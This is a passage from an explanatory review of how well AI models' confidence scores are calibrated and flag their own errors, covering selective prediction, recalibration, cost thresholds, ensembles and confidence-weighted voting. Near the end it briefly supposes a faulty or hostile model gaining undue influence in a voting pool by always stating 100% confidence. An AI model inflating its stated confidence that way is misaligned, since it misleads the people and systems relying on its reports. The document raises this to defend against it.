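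There is better evidence that the errors are systematic. Across different types of natural prompt, the highly certain errors recurred on the same questions much more often than randomly selected errors did. Methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low also missed many of these errors, but that is partly true by definition, since the researchers had selected errors with high certainty.

### Do larger models still make these errors?

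Both of Simhi's studies tested models that are now old and small, so it matters whether the problem shrinks as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question and counted the errors that a model repeated every time. As Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

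This study didn't test whether the models knew the right answers, so some of the errors may be misconceptions they learned in training. The results suggest searching for confident errors where models disagree, because different models rarely repeated the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B did so.

More recent models still often fail to recall facts they have learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the text that led up to it. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall without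 it.

A model counted as recalling a fact only if it answered each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time, including two that reversed the fact. The figures also include failures where the model was not confident.

Looking inside a model gives a less clear picture of what it knows. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, decoded the activations partway through eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In 23% to 42% of failures, the first token of the right answer scored higher than the alternatives they compared it with, such as other cities when the question asked for a city. Two other ways of reading the activations gave broadly similar rates but often identified different questions.

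When the researchers boosted the right answer's first token, most models produced that token in over 80% of the failed cases, but they gave the full correct answer in only 31% to 38%. A trace of the right answer inside a model therefore doesn't mean the model could have given it. The researchers also warn against treating these traces as beliefs.

A correct answer doesn't prove knowledge either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates and separately tested them on the two facts needed to decide. When a DeepSeek model chose correctly, it got both facts right only 62% of the time. Its average stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong choices, so confidence was little help in deciding which answers to check.

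Most users never see a model's probabilities, so they have to judge its certainty from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version missing essential information. For example, the incomplete question "Of which tribe was this chief?" didn't name the chief. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52% of those answers wrong, compared with 39% for the clear versions.

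Across both versions, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Models hedged more often when they were wrong (25%) than when they were right (11%), but hedging predicted errors barely better than guessing (AUC 0.56). Most of the wrong answers were plain statements, and only 2% used words like "definitely", so an answer without a hedge isn't necessarily highly confident. Plain statements also don't include a probability that readers can compare with the number of errors.

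## Does better calibration help a model flag its own mistakes?

Comparing expected with observed errors requires labels, but when a model is in use, someone has to decide whether to accept each answer before anyone knows if it is right. A common approach is *selective prediction*, in which the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person. In 2017, Guo and colleagues motivated calibration with the example of a diagnosis network that hands over to a doctor when its confidence is low.

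The main objection is that calibration describes averages, while catching a single mistake requires discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The ICLR blog post *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (2026) explains this with an image classifier that is right half the time.

### Four versions of one classifier

The classifier gives the same answers in all four versions below, and only its confidence in them changes. In every version except the constant one, half the images get a higher confidence and half a lower one.

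| Confidence | Accuracy at each level | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Accuracy on the half with higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% (chosen at random) |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 80% |

Three of the versions are perfectly calibrated, but they differ greatly in how well they flag errors. One gives every image a confidence of 0.5, so a reviewer may as well pick images at random. Another gives half the images a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, so a reviewer who checks the less confident half will find 80% of the errors.

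The version with 0.9 and 0.7 is badly overconfident, but it flags errors as well as the version with 0.8 and 0.2. It has the worst Brier score of the four, so someone choosing by Brier score would pick the constant 0.5 over it, even though the constant 0.5 can't flag anything.

Overconfidence still causes a problem when a developer has to choose the threshold. Suppose the developer wants 80% accuracy and trusts the model's confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Their average is 0.8, so the developer would accept every answer and get only 50% accuracy. By checking the answers on some labelled images, the developer would see that only those at 0.9 are accurate enough.

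The post also attributes some of the confusion to the word "overconfident". In everyday speech it usually describes someone's attitude to a particular decision, but in calibration it describes an average over many predictions. A model can stop being overconfident on average without getting any better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

### Why rescaling doesn't find more errors

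Many recalibration methods replace each confidence score s with a new score f(s), where f always increases. For any threshold t:

s ≥ t exactly when f(s) ≥ f(t)

Recalibration therefore doesn't change which sets of answers a threshold can select, although selecting the same set may require a different threshold. The best threshold rule still selects the same answers, and the AUC stays the same. In the example, changing 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.2 fixes the calibration completely, but a threshold of 0.5 now selects the same images that a threshold of 0.8 did before.

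No such function can improve the version with a constant 0.5, because it would give every answer the same new score. Some real models come close to stating a constant confidence. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested whether small language models that grade students' work could use their stated confidence to decide which cases to pass to a larger model. Gemini Lite stated only three different values and had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for Claude Haiku. With three values, a threshold can split the answers in only two ways.

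Some calibration methods do change how answers rank by confidence. Isotonic regression fits a step function and gives every answer on the same step the same confidence, which can discard useful distinctions. Temperature scaling can reorder inputs when there are more than two classes, but the benefit is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot tested three image networks on CIFAR-100 in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). Temperature scaling consistently lowered expected calibration error but hardly brought selective prediction closer to what a perfect ranking would achieve.

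A perfect ranking places every correct answer above every wrong one. With such a ranking, a classifier with 50% accuracy could answer half the images without a mistake. The version with 0.8 and 0.2 falls 20 percentage points short of that perfect accuracy, and the version with 0.6 and 0.4 falls 40 points short. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the shortfall can't exceed the sum of several contributions, including ranking errors, the limits of the classifier and noise in the data. Better confidence scores can't remove the whole shortfall, because some images are ambiguous even to the best possible classifier.

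Averaging five separately trained networks helped most in their experiments, and it changed the ranking much more than temperature scaling did. Further training can also change the ranking. For example, CalibSFT followed by reinforcement learning improved the AUC on questions outside mathematics.

The objection is much weaker against multicalibration, which uses information about the input as well as the original score. In the road sign example, every answer started with the same confidence, so the AUC was 0.50. The corrections for night and day photographs give the two groups different scores, which raises the AUC to 0.86.

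Rabanser and Papernot cite work by Gollakota and others showing that a model is strongly multicalibrated exactly when it can accurately predict its own errors. If a second program can predict a model's mistakes better than the model's confidence does, then that confidence is wrong for some groups of inputs. Calibration over many well-chosen groups comes much closer to a guarantee about a single answer than calibration over the whole population, which provides almost none.

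### Can calibration methods make errors harder to find?

Methods that change how a network trains can alter its ranking for better or worse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several that are known to improve calibration:

- *Mixup* trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.
- *Label smoothing* replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct label with a slightly lower one.
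- *Focal loss* gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly.

The table shows the results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| Training | AUC | Error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible shares accepted | Wrong answers accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 1.0% | 45% |
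| Mixup | 0.869 | 1.5% | 41% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 1.1% | 46% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 2.5% | 45% |

Mixup lowered the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.041 to 0.030 but made its confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Focal loss lowered ECE to 0.016 with almost no effect on this separation, as measured by AUC. Zhu and colleagues found that mixup and label smoothing made the network underconfident in its correct answers, so its confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped more.

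The last column shows that the harm depends on the threshold. Label smoothing made no difference at a lenient threshold that keeps 95% of the right answers, so the large fall in AUC must come from stricter thresholds. With label smoothing, more of the errors were among the network's most confident answers, where an overseer would least expect them. Mixup did slightly better than standard training at the lenient threshold on all four CIFAR-10 networks.

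The effects were smaller on CIFAR-100, where the same network's AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.840 with mixup and 0.829 with label smoothing. The researchers saw a similar pattern on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset. Temperature scaling made failure detection slightly worse when they chose the temperature on validation images. Even choosing it on the test images, which isn't possible in practice, brought only a negligible improvement.

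Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also made it harder to find errors on familiar ones. But calibration and discrimination don't necessarily conflict. The researchers improved both by training networks towards *flat minima*, settings of the weights where small changes barely affect performance.

In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) replied to the earlier paper by arguing that the right calibration method can help detect failures. They pointed out that methods designed to reduce overconfidence often make a network underconfident. Their method therefore used a separate temperature for each class, based on whether the network was over- or underconfident about it. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary temperature scaling lowered one network's ECE from 0.038 to 0.014, and their method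 lowered it to 0.011.

They then removed the most uncertain answers and measured accuracy on the rest. Only temperature scaling and their own method did better than the original network. Label smoothing started with the highest accuracy but fell behind after they removed just 5% of the images.

This result supports Ao and colleagues' main point, but it covers only one network on one dataset. It also agrees with Zhu's finding that label smoothing harms failure detection. The main disagreement is about temperature scaling. Its effect on the ranking is small in most experiments, so it isn't surprising that it helps in some and hurts in others.

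### How well do recent language models rank their answers?

Those experiments used older image classifiers. The most pessimistic recent result for language models comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026). Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Six models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and give their confidence. The 17-year-old wrote in a formal, hedged style, which many of the models attributed to an adult.

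In the table, accuracy and average confidence are for the version of the task without background information. The correlation between confidence and correctness also includes three versions with extra context or instructions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
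| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Stated confidence didn't help find errors for five of the six models. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Like the classifier that always outputs 0.5, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence close to its accuracy, but its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 percentage points, but it was the only model with a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, though the correlation was weak.

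The task was very narrow. Lee tested the models on the same three texts in more than a thousand sessions, and chose those texts because their style was misleading. The correlations may therefore mostly reflect whether a model was more confident about the text it tended to get wrong. The correlations also assume that the three answers in a session are independent, although one wrong match forces at least one other. Lee describes the work as a case study and warns against using its numbers as general error rates.

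*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) ran a much broader test, with 33 models answering up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The AUC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 19 of the models scored above 0.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones in Lee's study, scored 0.77. Most of these models' confidence is useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, though none came close to ranking them perfectly.

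Results on other tasks vary widely:

- In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.96 on 99 trivia questions, and a Claude Sonnet model's had 0.94. But DeepSeek got only nine of the questions wrong, so its result is imprecise.
- In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the AUC on 108 medical questions was 0.92 for GPT-5 but only 0.64 for GPT-5 nano. The older and also small GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.87. One model made no errors at all, which left nothing to measure.

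How well confidence flags errors depends on the subject as well as the model. In Cacioli's test, the average AUC was 0.75 for applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, but only about 0.66 for formal reasoning and natural science. A single threshold for all subjects would therefore catch errors less reliably in science. For individual models, the differences between subjects were mostly too noisy to rely on. The way a model is asked also matters. Among 20 of the models, stated confidence on MMLU did not correlate with how well the same models chose which answers to keep or withdraw in another test.

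Cacioli also shows that a higher AUC doesn't always mean a model has become less confident in its errors. He tested two newer models, both with a higher AUC than their predecessors, on questions that the predecessor had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B got 83% of Gemma 3 27B's 321 such questions right, but its confidence in the ones it still got wrong was almost unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 35% of Opus 4.1's 80 such questions right, but its confidence in the ones it still got wrong was 8 points lower on average.

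*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) evaluates an alternative to stated confidence called a *confidence head*, an extra component trained to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. It had an AUC of 0.88, mostly on reading comprehension questions. The model answered 81% of the questions correctly, and 95% of the answers that the head scored above 0.5 were correct. The figures imply that accepting only those answers kept about 65% of the total and caught more than four-fifths of the errors. A component like this can outperform any recalibration of the stated percentage if it uses information that the percentage leaves out.

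### What calibration adds

Even if calibration doesn't improve the ranking, it makes the scores usable as probabilities. Anyone using a calibrated model can then estimate how many errors it makes on new cases, without labels, by adding up each answer's probability of being wrong. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases, 600 with a confidence of 0.98 and 400 with 0.80. The expected number of errors is 600 × 0.02 + 400 × 0.20 = 92, of which 12 are among the 600 more confident answers.

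The developer still needs labels to calibrate the model and check the result, but the hospital or company using the model may not need to collect its own labels if its cases resemble the developer's. If they don't, the estimate can be badly wrong. The X-ray model from earlier would still predict an error rate of 1% at a hospital where it was wrong on 25% of images.

Calibration also lets people set a threshold directly from costs. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error. This is cheaper than a human review when:

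p > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If an error costs 100 times as much, it is 0.99. The formula assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they get 2% of cases wrong, each review in the first example effectively costs 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 times as much, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.93.

The table shows the 0.95 threshold applied to the same 1,000 cases with three sets of confidence scores. Each review counts as a loss of 1, and each error as a loss of 20.

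| Confidence on the 600 and the 400 cases | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.80 (calibrated) | 600 | 12 | 400 | 640 |
| 0.908 for all (calibrated, no discrimination) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 and 0.96 (overconfident) | 1,000 | 92 | 0 | 1,840 |

The calibrated model without discrimination is safe but saves no work, because the rule sends every case to a reviewer. The overconfident model is much worse than no model. But it ranks the cases as well as the best model does, so someone could use labelled data instead of good calibration to find the right threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would bring the cost down to 640.

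The post on ICLR Blogposts makes the same point with a bank that decides whom to lend to. With calibrated default probabilities, the bank can refuse exactly those loans that would lose money on average, without first collecting data on its own customers. The bank lends too little if the model overestimates the risk of default and too much if the model underestimates it. A calibrated model that can't tell good borrowers from bad ones will correctly predict that the bank can't make money by using it.

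Cost-based thresholds have two practical weaknesses. First, high thresholds are hard to check. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 answers, so a perfect score on a test of that size is only modest evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Second, the thresholds can fail on hidden slices. In the road sign example, the rule would accept every night photograph because the model's confidence, 0.995, is above the threshold of 0.95. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, that confidence implies an expected cost of 0.1 reviews per answer. The real error rate at night is 45%, so the expected cost is 9 reviews per answer.

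Finally, calibration makes confidence scores from different models comparable. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that assign a probability to the option they choose. The table shows four of them.

| Model | AUC | Answers at 0.90 or above | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.90 | 877 | 1.7% |
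| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.90 | 979 | 2.7% |
| Solar Decide | 0.81 | 1,017 | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.78 | 199 | 3.0% |

Kev 4B was slightly worse than Solar Decide at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its answers above the 0.90 threshold were far more reliable because it rarely gave an answer a high probability. A hospital that replaced Kev with Solar and kept the same threshold would accept five times as many answers, with more than three times the error rate. Calibrating both models would make a probability of 0.90 mean the same thing for each. Pooling their probabilities also requires this.

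## Why should models be calibrated before they are combined?

When models disagree about a case, a more confident model moves the combined result further, whether the pool averages probabilities or adds log-odds. An overconfident model therefore gets more influence than its accuracy justifies.

### Confidence as a voting weight

Suppose two models sort images into class 1 and class 2. On one image, model A chooses class 1 with a confidence of 0.99, but only 80% of its answers at that confidence are right. Model B, which is calibrated, chooses class 2 with a confidence of 0.90, so it gives class 1 a probability of 0.10. The last two columns of the table show the pooled probability of class 1.

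| | Model A | Model B | Average | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.545 | 0.92 |
| A corrected to its accuracy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The correction changes both rules' choice from class 1 to class 2. On the log-odds scale, it reduces the weight of A's vote from 4.6 to 1.4, while B's stays at 2.2. If the classes are equally common and the two models give independent evidence, the true probability of class 1 is 0.31, so the uncorrected pool would be wrong in 69% of such cases.

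With two models and two classes, averaging probabilities and adding log-odds always pick the class favored by the more confident model. With three models, the two rules can disagree. Suppose model A gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and two other models each give class 2 a probability of 0.80. Averaging gives class 1 a probability of 0.46, so class 2 wins. Adding log-odds gives class 1 a probability of 0.86, so class 1 wins. If A's confidence should have been 0.80, adding log-odds should have given class 1 a probability of only 0.20, and class 2 should have won under both rules.

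Averaging probabilities limits how much harm one overconfident model can do. If model A's confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the average of the three models rises by only 0.003. If their log-odds are added instead, the same change makes the pooled odds about 100 times higher. However, averaging also gives little extra weight to a model whose near-certainty is justified.

Some miscalibration has no effect on the combined answer. If every model's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, their sum is also twice as large, so the pooled probability is too extreme but the same class is still favoured. Miscalibration can change the answer when some models are more overconfident than others.

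### When adding log-odds is the best rule

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, prove that adding the logits of two models can be the best possible way to combine them. No other rule that uses only the two models' outputs has a lower error rate, provided that:

- both models are calibrated
- every class is equally common
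- the models' outputs are independent once the true label is known.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability on new evidence. Call the models' outputs r and s, and a possible label y. The probability of y given both outputs is proportional to how common y is, multiplied by how often both outputs occur together when y is the true label. Independence lets us split that second factor into one part for each model. Applying Bayes' rule again to each part gives:

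P(y | r, s) ∝ P(y | r) × P(y | s) / P(y)

If the models are calibrated, P(y | r) and P(y | s) are the probabilities they give to y. If the classes are also equally common, P(y) is the same for every label and doesn't affect the comparison. That leaves the product of the two models' probabilities, and multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits. The pool therefore gives each label its true probability given both outputs, so always choosing the most probable label produces the fewest errors.

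The calibration condition requires the probabilities of all the labels to be right for each full output. This is stricter than a low expected calibration error (ECE), which only requires average accuracy to be close to confidence at each confidence level. Temperature scaling doesn't guarantee the stricter condition.

When the classes differ in size, two models' log-odds can still be added if the starting log-odds are then subtracted once. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and two calibrated models with independent evidence each give a patient a 20% risk. Each model's evidence raises the patient's risk above the 10% average, so the combined risk should be more than 20%. Adding the two log-odds gives only 6%, because it counts the rarity of the disease twice. Subtracting the log-odds of the 10% base rate once gives the correct figure, 36%.

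Independence is the least realistic condition. It means that a bear photograph that confuses one model is no more likely than other bear photographs to confuse the second model, but models with similar training usually share some errors.

### Combining a standard and a robust model

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on 14 datasets, mostly of images, with a standard and a robust model for each. The standard model was trained normally, while the robust model's training or inputs made it rely less on clues that might not hold in other data, such as the background of a photograph. On average, the standard model was more accurate on familiar data and the robust model under distribution shift.

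The researchers chose a temperature for each model that made its average confidence match its accuracy on familiar validation data. They then averaged the two models' probabilities. The theorem is about adding logits, but they found that averaging probabilities was a little more reliable under distribution shift.

| | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.6% | 64.3% |
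| Robust model | 86.9% | 74.6% |
| Ensemble without calibration | 89.4% | 73.1% |
| Ensemble with tuned weights | about 90% | 72.1% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.0% | 74.7% |

Under distribution shift, the calibrated ensemble was hardly more accurate than the robust model alone, but it was about 3 percentage points more accurate on familiar data. A user therefore didn't have to choose between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift.

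The tuned ensemble had the lowest accuracy of the three ensembles under shift, although it also used labelled data. The researchers had chosen its weights to maximize accuracy on familiar data, which tends to favour the standard model. On a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects, tuning the weights on the logits lowered accuracy from 73% to 65%, while the robust model alone scored 77.5%.

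Calibration helped much more on some datasets than on others. On DomainNet, where the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, it raised the ensemble's accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%. That dataset accounts for more than half of the total improvement across the 11 datasets with natural shifts. On six of the others, the gain was 0.1 to 1.3 points.

In the remaining three datasets, a clue that helps in training misleads in the test. For example, most waterbirds in one training set appear against water and most landbirds against land, but the test includes many birds with the opposite background. A standard model that relies on the background is confidently wrong about those birds. On the worst-performing group of inputs in these datasets, the calibrated ensemble averaged about 75% accuracy, compared with 83% for the robust model and 61% for the standard one. The uncalibrated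 ensemble averaged about 72%, so calibration helped, but the robust model alone did better.

### Why calibration helped under shift

Calibrating the models on familiar data didn't keep them calibrated under shift. The standard model's ECE rose from 0.016 on familiar data to 0.113 under shift, and the robust model's rose from 0.023 to 0.068. To explain why the ensemble could still work, Kumar and colleagues describe two simple kinds of shift.

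In the first case, the features the standard model relies on are missing from the test data. Suppose it learned to recognize bears by the shaggy manes of sloth bears, and the test contains polar bears. If it has no other features to use, it gives every label the same logit. Adding the same number to all of the robust model's logits doesn't change their ranking, so the ensemble makes the same prediction as the robust model.

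In the second shift, both models' clues become weaker by the same factor. This makes both models overconfident by the same factor on the log-odds scale, which doesn't affect the ensemble's choice. The researchers prove that, with balanced classes, the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model under any mixture of these two shifts. They also prove that when the standard model's clues reverse, the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of the two models, as it did in the experiments.

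Real shifts fit this explanation only loosely. In one dataset, models identify six types of land from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. On the test data, the standard model had an average confidence of 72% but was right 56% of the time. The robust model was less confident (66%) and more accurate (60%). The standard model's clues hadn't disappeared, since that would have made its six logits equal and its confidence 17%. The two models weren't equally overconfident either. Yet the ensemble was about as accurate as the robust model, at 61%. A model can be too confident on average and still add useful information on the cases where the other model is unsure.

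Li and Hoiem's comparison of methods for unfamiliar images supports the general approach, since an ensemble of calibrated models performed best overall.

### When calibration makes little difference

Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, found much less benefit from calibration. They combined image classifiers by averaging their logits, and two copies of a medium-sized network matched the accuracy of a much larger one with about half the computation. They warn that overconfident models could dominate the average. But calibrating the models first had only a small effect on the ensemble's accuracy, so they left calibration out of their main experiments.

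The two studies are compatible. The networks in *Wisdom of Committees* were only slightly underconfident, which the researchers attribute to label smoothing, and many of the ensembles combined networks from the same family with similar training. Calibration therefore had little difference in confidence to correct. Kumar and colleagues combined models with very different training, and cite earlier work in which calibration didn't help ensembles whose members differed only in random seed.

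Before calibrating, a developer can compare the member models' reliability diagrams to see whether calibration is likely to change the pool's answers. If the curves are all close together, it probably won't change many of them, though it may still change how far anyone should trust the pooled probability.

### Voting among answers from one language model

Language models often give free-form answers instead of a probability for every possible label, so people usually combine their answers by voting. The simplest method is to sample several answers to the same question and choose the most common one. *Confidence-weighted voting* instead adds up the confidence for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

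Suppose a model answers a question five times. Three samples give 12, with confidences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and two give 15, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. The answer 12 wins a plain vote by three to two, but 15 wins by 1.7 to 1.4 if each vote is weighted by its confidence.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested a version of this method on nine open models from 2024 and four sets of reasoning questions:

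1. Sample several solutions to the question.
2. Show the model each solution and measure its confidence in it.
3. Turn the confidences into weights with a softmax, using a temperature chosen on held-out questions.
4. Choose the answer with the largest total weight.

A very high temperature gives all the solutions almost equal weight, as in a plain vote, while at a very low one the most confident solution determines the answer. With the best measure of confidence, a weighted vote over 10 samples was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6, a 46% reduction in samples. Without the softmax, the reduction was only 32%, so the scale of the weights matters even within a single model.

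The researchers then compared four measures of confidence. The third column shows how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question.

| Measure of confidence | ECE after temperature scaling | Right answer more confident | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52% | 10% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59% | 31% |
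| Probability of the token for "correct" | 0.030 | 62% | 46% |

The measure with the lowest ECE saved the fewest samples. A vote on one question needs confidence that separates right from wrong answers to that question, while ECE is measured across all questions together. Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If its confidence is 0.95 on every easy question and 0.05 on every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated. But all its answers to any one question then have the same weight, so weighting the vote by confidence doesn't change the result.

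*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is the best rule when voters are equally accurate, so weighting their votes gains nothing. It gives repeated samples from one model as an example. This result treats the samples as interchangeable, so confidence scores can improve on a plain majority only if they contain information about which samples are wrong.

A model's confidence sometimes fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) tried the confidence measure that worked best for Taubenfeld's team and got an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so weights based on it would tend to favour wrong answers. The paper warns that small models trained with reinforcement learning and sampled at a high temperature may not give reliable confidence. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) adds that confidence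 often fails to separate right from wrong solutions on difficult problems, where plain voting also tends to fail.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model to be calibrated improves its votes. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani's team found that confidence-weighted voting beat both a plain vote and choosing the most confident answer, using a model trained with their reward for accurate confidence. But *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a small loss with the same kind of training:

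| Training | Plain vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Damani's reward | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Reward based on a margin in confidence | 73.3% | 74.8% |

The differences are small, but they fit Taubenfeld's finding that a vote needs a gap in confidence between right and wrong answers to the same question. Rewarding calibration encourages that gap less directly than rewarding the gap itself.

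Even crude confidence ratings can improve a vote among answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks. Counting "very confident" answers three times and "moderately confident" ones twice beat a plain vote, and weighting answers by scores from 0 to 10 worked better still. The paper treats this as evidence that the confidence ranked answers usefully, not that it was calibrated.

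### Voting among different language models

Different models can be overconfident or underconfident to different degrees, while samples from one model share the same tendency. If one model is 90% confident in its answer and another is 70% confident in a different answer, the first answer may still be less likely to be correct.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that if the models are independent and the question has two possible answers, the best weight for each model is the log-odds of its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the best model should win even when the other two agree on the opposite answer. If the weights were the accuracies themselves, the two weaker models would win by 1.4 to 0.9.

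This helps explain a null result in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026), which combined three fairly small models and weighted each vote by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was right 73.2% of the time and a plain vote 73.4%. The models were overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 83%, but the voting rule also limited how much confidence could affect the result. Most questions had two possible answers. If all three models state a confidence above 50%, any two that agree have a total weight above 1, so the third can't outvote them.

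Confidence has more influence when there are many models and many possible answers. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) combined 18 open models on programming problems, where running a program shows whether it is correct. For each model, the method keeps running averages of stated confidence and accuracy in three confidence bands. It multiplies the model's next stated confidence by the ratio of accuracy to average confidence in that band. If a model has averaged 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, a new answer at 90% counts as 60%. It also blends in the model's overall record when a band contains few answers, and gives more weight to recent results.

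| Problems | ECE, stated | ECE, corrected | Correct program chosen, stated | Correct program chosen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.128 | 0.020 | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| MBPP | 0.175 | 0.019 | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 0.727 | 0.130 | 13.9% | 27.9% |

The correction doubled accuracy on BigCodeBench, the hardest set. Models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate there (a correlation of −0.69), so stated confidence gave the most weight to some of the worst models. When one model was right and another wrong on the same problem, the more confident one was right only 42% of the time before the correction and 63% after. The improvement on HumanEval was too small to distinguish from chance.

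These results depend partly on how ties are broken. The vote counts two programs as the same answer only if their text is identical, apart from minor differences such as blank lines at either end. When the vote used stated confidence, the leading programs tied on 60% to 79% of problems, and a fixed order of models decided the winner. If ties are broken at random, the expected improvements are 8.8 points on HumanEval, 10.6 on MBPP and 12.8 on BigCodeBench, which makes the overall finding stronger than it appears in the table on two of the three sets.

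Armstrong's experiment is closer to choosing a program by the track record of the model that wrote it than to a vote in which many models support the same answer. It doesn't show that the pool beats the best single model. The method also requires checking whether each model's answer was right, including answers the pool rejected. When Armstrong updated only the most confident model on each problem, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.30 to 0.34 in tests that moved from easier problems to BigCodeBench.

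### Weights that ignore stated confidence

If models' answers are weighted by stated confidence, a faulty or hostile model can gain influence by always stating 100%. Stan and Napoletano avoid this by ignoring stated confidence and weighting each model's contributions by its estimated reliability. About 25 labelled questions are enough to make that estimate.

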